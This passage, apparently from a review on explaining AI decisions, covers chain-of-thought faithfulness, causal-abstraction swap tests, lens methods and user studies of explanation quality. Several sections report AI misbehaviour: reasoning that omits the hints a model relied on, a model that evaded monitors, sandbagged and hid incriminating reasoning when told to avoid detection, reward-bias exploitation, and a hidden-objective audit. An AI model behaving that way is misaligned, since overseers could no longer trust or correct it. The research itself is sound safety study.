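The increase in trust may not have come only from understanding the charts better. Under the prompt, the language model had to finish with how the chart helps users and include any improvements in accuracy. Readers of one text therefore learned that heat maps had raised factory inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This could increase someone's trust even if they still couldn't read the heat map. To separate the two effects, a study could leave out such results and ask people to predict the model's output.

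*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) criticizes research on these narratives more broadly, saying that it has relied on ratings, comprehension surveys and automated grading. The paper's title calls the narratives "trust heuristics rather than decision aids", meaning that people treat a well-written explanation as a sign that the system is reliable.

### When a model explains its own answer

If a language model made the loan decision and then explained it, the bank would have no separate contributions to check the explanation against. According to *Explainability of Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, such an explanation is generally a story written afterwards to convince the reader, not a verifiable record of the model's computation.

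A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it seems to be better evidence of how the model reached the answer than an explanation written afterwards. But a model may use information that doesn't appear in its chain of thought, and researchers test for this in several ways.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to put a hint in the prompt. Suppose a loan application includes a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If adding the note changes the decision, but the written reasoning mentions only the applicant's debt, the reasoning has left out a factor in the decision. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models, which learn to work through problems before answering, mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. It adds that reasoning models are still more faithful than other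 language models. The figure covers only hints, so it doesn't measure how much of models' written reasoning is false overall.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, add mistakes to it or reword it to see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after they corrupt a step, it probably didn't depend on that step. Results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

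*Position* (2026) describes a third test, in which the tester changes whatever was decisive according to the model's explanation, as in the earlier example of deleting a football match from an assistant's calendar. The test requires no access to the model's internals, but someone has to run it for each explanation they want to rely on.

Written reasoning is more informative for some tasks than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that this reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, as it might in a long calculation. But a model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer, and the extra reasoning may be just as easy to read.

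Models' explanations of themselves can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that they help predict how a model will behave when the input changes. However, an explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer about 7% of the time with leading models and 15% with two small ones. In one medical dataset, this happened most often when the change was to whether the patient had received radiation therapy, although the tumour's grade influenced the model more. An explanation may therefore mislead people about a lesser factor even when it is reliable about the main one.

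Another difficulty is that a model can control what it writes about its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra does this better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks.

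These tests show what Astra can do when someone asks it to hide its intentions, not how often it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside unrelated text, and judged it less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. But OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

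## Can findings about a network's internals be turned into explanations for people?

Besides reading what a language model writes about itself, developers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability is research into which internal parts and steps produce a network's behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers still don't understand how a network does what it does, even though they know every weight, can repeat any experiment exactly and can change any internal value. A list of the network's billions of multiplications would be a complete description, but nobody could follow it. People need a higher-level description, such as "it adds the first two numbers, then the third".

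Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that turning findings about a network's internals into explanations is necessary. They say most explainability research explains a system piece by piece, so it doesn't show how the whole system works, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe. They recommend coordinating several methods, as biologists do when they study how the parts of an organism work together. This is a good argument when the explanation is for developers and regulators, but a weaker one when it is for a loan applicant, who wants to know about one decision.

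A high-level description leaves out almost all the detail. Overton wanted explanations to connect different levels, but the connection also needs a test.

### Swapping one internal state for another

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple account correctly describes a more complicated system. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher thinks it first computes x + y, then adds z. She can test this by swapping internal states:

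1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the state that supposedly holds x + y. If the account is right, this state represents 9.
3. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace that state with the recorded one.
4. Compare the output with the account's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network outputs 12, the state affects the output as x + y should. This is better evidence that the network uses x + y than being able to read x + y from the state, because networks can carry information they don't use.

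But this particular swap can't show which two numbers the network adds first. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them gives 12. A different second input separates the possibilities:

| What the state holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (10, 20, 40) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x + y | 12 | 33 |
| y + z | 12 | 61 |
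| x + z | 12 | 52 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 70 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. They report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines as the proportion of pairs for which the network and the account agree after the swap. A high score supports the account for inputs like those tested. If every test used small positive numbers, the network might still do something different with large or negative ones.

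### When neurons share the information

Networks often spread one piece of information over several neurons. Suppose the adding network has two neurons in its middle layer and outputs their average:

| | First neuron (x + y + 3z) | Second neuron (x + y − z) | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input (1, 2, 3) | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Input (4, 5, 6) | 27 | 3 | 15 |
| (1, 2, 3) with the first neuron replaced | 27 | 0 | 13.5 |
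| (1, 2, 3) with the second neuron replaced | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| (1, 2, 3) with only x + y replaced | 18 | 6 | 12 |

Neither neuron holds x + y by itself, but the two together do. Adding the first neuron's value to three times the second's and dividing by 4 gives x + y, which is 3 for the first input and 9 for the second. The researcher can replace the 3 with 9, leave z unchanged and convert the result back into neuron values.

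This conversion is an alignment map, which *Parasite Features* (2026) describes as a learned, reversible function that exposes variables hidden in the activations. In real networks, researchers don't know the right map in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search adjusts the map, without changing the network, until the swaps produce the outputs that the account predicts.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that determines whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, a pair of matching diamonds and a pair of matching faces show the same relation because both pairs match. Researchers suspected that the network computed whether each pair matched and then compared the two results. They found no separate groups of neurons for the two results, but they recovered both using a linear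 map, which combines neuron values by weighted sums.

### Can a flexible map prove anything?

A map can make the test too easy by doing part of the calculation itself. Suppose the middle layer only stores copies of x, y and z, and the network adds all three in its last step. A map could calculate x + y from the copies, replace 3 with 9 and turn the result back into copies that add up to 12. The swap would succeed even though the network has no separate step for x + y, and it would also succeed for y + z.

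Addition is so simple that a linear map can do this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, the problem extends to any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task. The proof mainly requires that every layer keep all the information about the input, that every output still be reachable from each layer, and that the algorithm fit into the network. They consider these conditions realistic but acknowledge exceptions.

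They also tested language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm first identifies the order of the names, then uses that order to choose a name. With flexible maps, swaps agreed with this algorithm 100% of the time in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Flexible maps also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that couldn't do the task, though less accurately.

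Linear maps were more discriminating. As one larger model trained, the maps' accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to trust linear maps here, though they can't formally justify the preference. Some small networks are known to store information in ways that a linear map would miss.

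Geiger and colleagues accept the proof. They agree that a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable map exists, but they don't think every such claim explains much. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the method described above, she should also be able to use it on arrows once she can tell up from down.

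Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. When they tested a flexible map on names it hadn't seen during training, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which internal variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changes to a task, such as giving a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

According to the reply, a successful swap is only the first piece of evidence. The researcher with the adding network would also need to test the map on numbers she didn't use to fit it, and to check that the same procedure fails on an untrained network.

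### Putting labels on internal features

Researchers need a proposed account to run a swap test, but they often don't know what to look for in a language model. In that case, they can use a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are internal to the network, unlike the input features in the loan model, and researchers still have to work out what each one means.

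A language model can write the label. It reads passages in which the feature is strongly active and describes what they have in common. A second model is given only the label and predicts how active the feature will be in other passages. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 in this way to label neurons in GPT-2.

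Here is an invented example, with activations from 0 to 10:

| Passage | Actual activation | Predicted from "debt" | Predicted from "personal loans" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "She owes the bank £50,000" | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| "He repaid his mortgage" | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| "I owe you an apology" | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| "The national debt rose" | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| "They had soup for lunch" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label "personal loans" scores almost 1, and the label "debt" scores 0.62. Without the passage about the national debt, "debt" would score 0.92. A label can therefore look accurate because the test contains no near misses.

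The procedure resembles forward simulation, except that a language model makes the predictions, and it predicts when one feature is active instead of what the network outputs. A person might not make the same predictions from the same label. The score also doesn't show how the feature affects the output. A feature for personal loans could be active whenever an application mentions a mortgage, even if it has no effect on the decision.

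Researchers can also label a feature by the words it makes the model more likely to produce. This label describes the feature's effects, so it may differ from a label based on what activates the feature.

### Reading internal states as words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a cheaper way to get words from a model's activations, which they tested mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. They measured how small changes at each layer affect the model's final state, then averaged these effects over a thousand prompts. Leaving out a scaling step, the calculation is:

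word scores = output weights × average effect × internal state

The highest-scoring words form the readout. Averaging matters because the same state may lead to different words in different sentences, and the lens is meant to capture the general tendency.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output weights directly to its internal state. It works best in late layers because earlier layers encode information differently. Another method, the tuned lens, is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps.

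In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the readout from the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step, such swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

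Swapping the intermediate word, "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8", did. This suggests that the model used "spider" to reach the answer, rather than that the direction for "spider" contained some of the answer.

The readout covers only part of what happens inside the model. The part of an activation that the lens can express in words never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variation, but it was unusually important for questions with an unstated step. In a test with 90 questions, the researchers used another method to identify the internal pattern for each unstated step, then split it into a part the lens could express and a remainder. Swapping the part the lens could express changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder, even though the remainder was much larger.

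### What a list of words leaves out

A word in the readout may have no effect on the output. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in its readouts whatever the task. When the task was to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap. It would therefore be wrong to say that the model continued in Spanish because "Spanish" was in the readout, even though the readout was accurate.

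The readout also doesn't show how its words are related. Gurnee and colleagues note that it could list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without connecting them. If a language model processed a loan application and the readout was "age", "debt" and "risk", the applicant might conclude that the bank had counted her age against her. Jacovi and colleagues' objection to highlighted words applies here too, because readers have to supply the connection themselves. If another language model turned the list into a sentence, it would also have to guess the connection, and the sentence would hide that it was a guess.

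Some words in the readout can also lead people to see emotions in the model. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. The topic usually appeared in the readout anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials. "Damn" never appeared when they told the model to think about the topic. A reader could easily take this for annoyance at failing. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model was monitoring itself, but acknowledge that the instruction alone might have produced the word.

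The lens also has simpler limitations. It assigns a direction to each token (a word or part of a word), so it can show "prompt" and "injection" but not the phrase "prompt injection". Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some readouts from later layers.

Other methods produce whole sentences. One has the model describe its own activation, another trains a model to answer questions about activations, and a third turns an activation into text that a second model must use to reconstruct the activation. Gurnee and colleagues say that these methods can express relationships the lens can't, but need more resources and are more likely to describe things that aren't in the activation. Readers have less to guess than they do with single words, but more to check.

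The lens is at least easy for others to try. The article *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open model.

### Choosing between explanations

Two explanations of the same network can both seem convincing and still conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two research teams that studied how the same model performs a mathematical task and proposed incompatible mechanisms.

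Their first paper sets four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. The explanation must be about the network itself and not the wider system around it, refer to things that really exist inside the network, trace the steps from cause to result, and make predictions that could prove false.

They also distinguish matching a network's outputs from matching its steps. Suppose a network adds three numbers by computing x + y, then adding z. The explanation "it adds y + z, then x" always gives the right total, so it has what they call behavioural faithfulness, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness because its intermediate values are wrong.

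The second paper asks how to choose between valid explanations. It collects "explanatory virtues" from several philosophies of science, including these:

| Virtue | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the existing data probable |
| Fruitfulness | It also makes new data probable |
| Simplicity | It mentions few things, has a short description or needs only a short program |
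| Unification | It connects observations that would otherwise seem separate |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes to it make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about neural networks |

The paper gives formulas for most of these. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase this score:

log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose the explanation of the adding network fails on one input, and the researcher adds an exception for it. If the exception improves the first term by 3 but adds 10 to the complexity, the score falls by 7, so she should leave it out. The penalty for complexity discourages people from rescuing a bad explanation with one exception after another.

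Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification and general principles. Fruitfulness is close to the standard that Geiger and colleagues use to answer the objection about flexible maps.

The virtues are meant to indicate truth, so they don't depend on the explainee's question or what she already knows. Even simplicity in this sense doesn't make an explanation usable. The formula for the loan model is short and accurate, but the applicant couldn't use it. People may also value simplicity too highly, as Lombrozo's students did when they preferred a single disease to a more probable pair of diseases.

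The project also depends on people being able to understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture. If a network instead relies on thousands of small, unrelated rules, a true explanation might be too long for anyone to follow.

### From an internal state to an answer

Swap tests could provide information that feature scores don't. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network, and its engineers find an internal state that tracks debt relative to income. The applicant's ratio is 1.67 (£50,000 ÷ £30,000) and her friend's is 0.29 (£10,000 ÷ £35,000). The engineers run the applicant's details through the network but replace that internal state with her friend's, and the network approves her.

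The bank could then write, "Our model compares what you owe with what you earn. You owe more than a year's income and your friend owes much less, which is why the decisions differed." This answers the applicant's question about her friend and explains how the model used the figures, so she doesn't have to guess.

The bank shouldn't add that she will be approved if she reaches her friend's ratio. The swap changes one internal state and leaves the others unchanged, whereas repaying a real debt could change many of them. To give her advice, the bank would have to run the whole model on a changed application.

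### Have people used these findings to debug a model?

Engineers have used internal features for practical tasks, such as building classifiers or removing knowledge from a model. This does not show that reading the features' labels helps a person understand the model better.

Gurnee and colleagues report a use closer to debugging. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. But a telling word is much easier to spot in a long list when you already know what is wrong with the model.

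A blind test avoids this problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden objective without telling them what it was. Three teams found it, using methods that included features from sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the model into revealing itself. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

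This result is encouraging, but the three successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, so their success doesn't show how much the features contributed. They were also experienced AI researchers, who are more likely than most people to notice when a feature's label might be wrong.

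## Does a faithful or satisfying explanation produce understanding?

Developers often judge an explanation method by its faithfulness, assuming that people learn more from an accurate account of a model. Researchers who run user studies often ask people to rate explanations instead, assuming that a satisfied person has understood. Experiments partly support the first assumption but give little support to the second.

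### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first assumption by making explanations less accurate in controlled steps. Most earlier studies had used images, which people can often classify without help. In one of those studies, more accurate explanations were associated with worse predictions on some datasets, perhaps because the explanations were more complicated.

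Baer and colleagues used line graphs that participants couldn't interpret from prior knowledge. Each graph followed a random path of 200 points, with an added peak or valley 30 points wide. A simulated AI labelled graphs with an added peak "Class A" and those with an added valley "Class B". A heat map highlighted the added peak or valley but didn't show which label the AI had chosen, so participants still had to work out what the highlighted shape meant.

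For three of the four groups, the researchers moved the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature. The 200 participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for another 20 without feedback. They also described the pattern they thought the AI used. Guessing would score 50%:

| Correctness of the heat map | Labels predicted correctly | People who described the right pattern |
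| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted significantly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 85% and 100% is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The study therefore doesn't show whether a slightly inaccurate explanation makes people's predictions worse.

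Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 100% and 70%, since accuracy barely fell after that. But the averages also fit a steady decline that stops when people are guessing. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points in the first step and 8.1 in the second, which left it only 4.4 points above chance.

Even perfect heat maps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, while many of the others did little better than guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody correctly predicted more than 15.

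Some people could also predict the labels but not state the rule. Of the 23 who did well with perfect heat maps, 12 described the right pattern, 9 described a wrong one and 2 found none. The other 11 may have learned to use the heat map without learning the rule, or they may have struggled to put an abstract shape into words.

Every group in the study had a heat map, so the results can't show whether inaccurate maps were merely useless or drew people away from the right place. Real methods also make errors other than slightly misplaced highlights. And 85% here means 85% overlap with a known feature, which isn't comparable with a score of 0.85 on another measure of faithfulness. Readers therefore can't use these results to decide whether SHAP or LIME is accurate enough.

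### What satisfaction scales measure

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which introduced the widely used Explanation Satisfaction Scale, defines satisfaction as how far people feel they understand the system, so the scale measures a feeling by design. Its developers turned attributes of good explanations from psychology, such as sufficient detail, completeness and usefulness, into statements that people rate.

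A scale's developers then need to check its reliability, meaning whether the statements measure the same thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k statements with an average correlation of r between them, a common version is:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Baer and colleagues used five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Correlations between ratings of the statements ranged from 0.65 to 0.83, which implies very high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha between about 0.90 and 0.96). But none of the five had an average correlation above 0.24 with how well people predicted the AI, so what the ratings consistently measured was mostly not the ability to predict.

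It takes more work to establish that a scale is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) illustrates the process with a scale that measures how understandable a model's input features are. Its developers drafted statements from earlier research, revised them with experts and collected a large set of responses. They used factor analysis to find which statements people answered in similar ways, then tested whether the same structure fitted the final scale. They add that researchers often skip such steps or report them inconsistently. Baer and colleagues note that even the Explanation Satisfaction Scale lacks this kind of validation.

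Even a validated satisfaction scale would measure a feeling, which does not prove understanding. Similarly, when a dialogue ends because the listener has no more questions, the listener may still not have understood.

Many studies rely on people's own judgment of whether they understand an explanation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists how researchers measured understanding, and many of the entries are statements such as "Explanations are easily understandable." A few studies tested understanding instead, for example by asking participants which three factors had most influenced a cancer diagnosis.

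Even having users complete a task may not test whether they understand an explanation. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), users of an explanation tool completed tasks such as producing SHAP scores. A task counted as successful if the explanation appeared and the user interpreted it aloud. As stated, this criterion doesn't require the interpretation to be correct.

### Comparing ratings with performance

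Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation at Georgia Tech. The 286 participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, with suggestions from a virtual agent that was wrong five times. They then rated 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning", for a total between 30 and 210:

| Explanation | Average rating |
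| --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | 177 |
| Similar cases | 172 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 |
| Feature scores | 167 |
| Percentage of experts choosing each answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | 164 |
| None | 158 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 |

People rated the probabilities significantly lower than every other explanation, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly. Across all participants, the correlation between ratings and correct answers was only 0.15, so ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in performance.

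Such ratings can be only loosely related to an explanation. The group that received no explanations gave an average score of 158, equivalent to 5.3 out of 7 for each statement, although many of the statements were about explanations. These people may have been rating the agent's suggestions or the agent itself.

The performance results are weaker evidence than they seem. With about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also wrote all the explanations by hand, so there was no model to understand, and a correct answer showed only that the participant had made a good decision.

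*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also reports that people consistently feel that ordinary counterfactuals help them understand a model, but several studies that tested their understanding found no such benefit. In the paper's own experiment, counterfactuals with a range of values significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation, but those with a single value did not. For the loan applicant, using a range would mean replacing "with a debt of £10,000, you would have been approved" with "with any debt up to £10,000".

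In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding changed much less than their performance did. With perfect heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heat maps were 70% and 55% correct, most people performed close to chance, but 40% and 37% still agreed.

Ratings also correlated with performance only when the heat maps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43). When the heat maps were less accurate, most correlations were close to zero. Even with fully correct heat maps, ratings were only slightly related to performance among people who predicted well, and hardly at all among those who predicted poorly. This analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, but if the pattern replicates, ratings would be least informative when an explanation is inaccurate or people haven't understood it, which is when designers most need to know that something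 is wrong.

### Explanations that contain no information

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but gives people no new information. Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, after finding that people would accept an uninformative reason for a small inconvenience.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used placebic explanations to test whether people rate explanations higher when they contain useful information. The study asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. A person who claims later gets larger monthly payments but for fewer years. Participants practised on 10 cases and saw the best age after each answer. One group saw only that age, while the others also saw an explanation. For someone who should claim at 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 would bring the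 most benefits in the long run. The informative explanation was that this person would live a long time, so they should wait for larger payments.

Everyone then answered 10 new cases without explanations. These are the average errors:

| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 2.52 years |

The informative explanations reduced the average error by about half a year compared with the placebic ones, but both groups were about equally satisfied with the agent that gave the explanations. A statistical test ruled out a difference in satisfaction of more than half a point on a seven-point scale, though only narrowly (p = 0.048).

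People rated the informative explanations as slightly more helpful, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). Helpfulness ratings rose with performance (the correlation with error was −0.32), but participants had seen their errors and earnings during the test, so they may have judged the explanations by how well they had done. The Georgia Tech study has the same problem, because it showed people the correct answers and a running score before they gave their ratings.

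*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, compared placebic and informative explanations for chess puzzles. The placebic explanation for a move might be that it was the most advantageous, while the informative one was that it attacked the king and a rook at once. Ratings of the two kinds again didn't differ significantly.

Researchers in both studies expected people to prefer a placebic explanation to none, but found no significant difference. *Features of Explainability* (2022) also found that people were less satisfied with causal explanations than with no explanation. But Shymanski and colleagues cite a small study in which placebic explanations raised trust as much as real ones, and another in which they did so only if people thought a human had written them. So people don't automatically like any text that resembles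 an explanation, but they may not notice when an explanation is empty.

### What should researchers compare an explanation with?

If people do better with an explanation than without one, the information in it may not be the reason. The text may have made them slow down, or given them more confidence in good advice. Some studies also compare people who have an AI's advice and an explanation with people who have no AI at all. Here is an invented example in which everyone answers the same questions:

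| Help | Correct answers | Apparent benefit of the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 17 points |
| The AI's answer | 72% | 5 points |
| The AI's answer and a placebic explanation | 75% | 2 points |
| The AI's answer and a real explanation | 77% | – |

The last column shows how much better people did with the real explanation than with each kind of help. Only the 2-point difference comes from the information in the explanation.

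A 2026 meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found the first part of this pattern in real studies. On average, people performed better with AI advice and explanations than with no support, but only a little better than with AI advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies. Studies whose design or reporting put them at higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits, so the average improvement may be overestimated.

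The chess experiment shows the placebo's effect more directly. During practice, people given placebo explanations scored significantly higher than people given none. Without a placebo group or a later test, researchers could have concluded that the explanations taught people something. In the later test without help, the placebo group had the lowest average of the three groups, significantly below the group given informative explanations.

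Comparing an explanation with a placebo can also reveal a benefit that comparing it with no explanation would hide. In the chess experiment, the rest of the screen briefly blurred whenever an explanation appeared, so people without explanations were interrupted less. The researchers suspect that the blurring annoyed the other groups. A placebic explanation interrupts people as much as a real one, so comparing the two removes the effect of the interruption. In the Social Security experiment, too, the informative explanations looked better against the placebo (0.53 years) than against no explanation (0.35 years).

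### Who takes part in the tests?

The share of papers that test their methods on people is uncertain. Suh and colleagues found 0.7%, and argue that the true share would be only 7% even if their search had missed nine out of ten such studies. The estimate of about one in five comes from the review of leading AI conferences, which may not be typical.

Suh and colleagues found that even among relevant papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned something like a user evaluation, only 54% had tested their method on people. Some of the rest had only compared their method's output with labels people had supplied earlier.

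Of the 128 papers with a human study, 13 don't report how many people took part, and many leave out the participants' expertise or whether they knew the researchers. Many studies relied on college students, even for tools meant for pilots or doctors, and some had only two or three experts.

The field is large, so even a small share of it amounts to many studies. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) found 100 relevant articles on search engines, recommenders and similar systems alone. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 evaluations from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 33 involved general or non-expert users, 29 experts in the subject, such as radiologists and fraud analysts, and 17 both technical and non-technical users.

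Only one of the 79 evaluations included people who reported a visual impairment, and it gave few details about how they were accommodated. Three considered colour blindness. Yet most of the explanations were visual. SHAP appeared in 33 papers and LIME in 30, usually as charts. A blind loan applicant may get no explanation from a faithful bar chart, but a screen reader could read her a sentence with the same scores.

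Participants' own expectations can affect the results too. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 students and research staff chose the best heat maps for pictures of animals. They preferred one method overall, but their choices also depended on which features they considered important, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. They may have just liked the maps that matched their own reasoning. The survey measured only preferences, and Stefanowski concludes that a simple satisfaction questionnaire isn't enough to evaluate an explanation.

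### How to test a presentation

In Stefanowski's account, early participants were also confused because each method drew its heat maps differently. The student running the project had to redraw them all in one style, since people might otherwise have preferred a method for its colours. Conversely, researchers who want to know which presentation works best need to keep the raw explanation the same, or they can't tell whether people learned from the presentation or from better information.

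The loan model is suitable for such a test because its feature scores are exact. Participants would learn about it from past applicants, including the one the bank declined, and each group would see one of these with every decision:

| Group | What people see |
| --- | --- |
| Decision only | "Declined" |
| Placebo | "Declined. The model considered this person's income, debt and years in the job." |
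| Table | "Declined", with income −0.9, debt −0.6, years in job +0.4 |
| Full sentence | "Declined. Income lowered the score by 0.9 and debt by 0.6, while years in the job raised it by 0.4." |
| Short sentence | "Declined. Income counted most against this person, followed by debt." |

Everyone would also see each applicant's income, debt and years in the job, so the placebo would add nothing new. The table and the full sentence contain the same scores, so any difference in results between them would come from the wording. The short sentence leaves some information out, so comparing it with the full sentence would test whether selecting causes helps. A group that did no better than the placebo group would have gained little from the information in its explanation.

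Existing studies use parts of this design. *Explanation Navigator* kept the type of explanation the same and varied the accompanying guidance. One version of the guidance only told people what the explanation didn't cover, which may have made them more aware of the gaps. Adding further information made the explanation of feature scores seem detailed enough again. This is useful evidence about guidance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of presentation, because one version contained more information. Truss and colleagues used a different explanation method in each of their seven scenarios, so they couldn't separate the effects of method and scenario.

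After practice, people would predict the model's decisions for new applicants without seeing the scores, since the scores would reveal the answer. The new cases should also expose likely misunderstandings. For example, someone who thinks only debt matters would misjudge applicants with small debts but low incomes. Cognitive models of users could suggest other cases, but people would still have to take the test.

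Researchers should collect ratings before the test and again after it, but before participants see their scores. In an earlier study that Shymanski and colleagues cite, people rated their own understanding lower after having to demonstrate it. The study should treat test scores as the main result and report ratings separately, as *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) does.

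A second version could give half of each group false scores, for instance by swapping the scores for income and debt. If a well-written sentence raised ratings just as much with false scores as with true ones, a bank couldn't rely on those ratings to find errors.

The number of participants matters because differences between presentations may be small. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a one-sided test, a rough formula is:

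people per group = 12.4 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points and a difference of 8.6 points, which requires about 50 people per group. The scores at 100% and 85% correctness varied more, with a combined standard deviation of about 21 points. Detecting the 6.6-point difference between those groups would have taken about 125 people in each. If scores varied as much in the loan experiment, detecting a difference of that size between any two of its five groups would take about 625 people in total.
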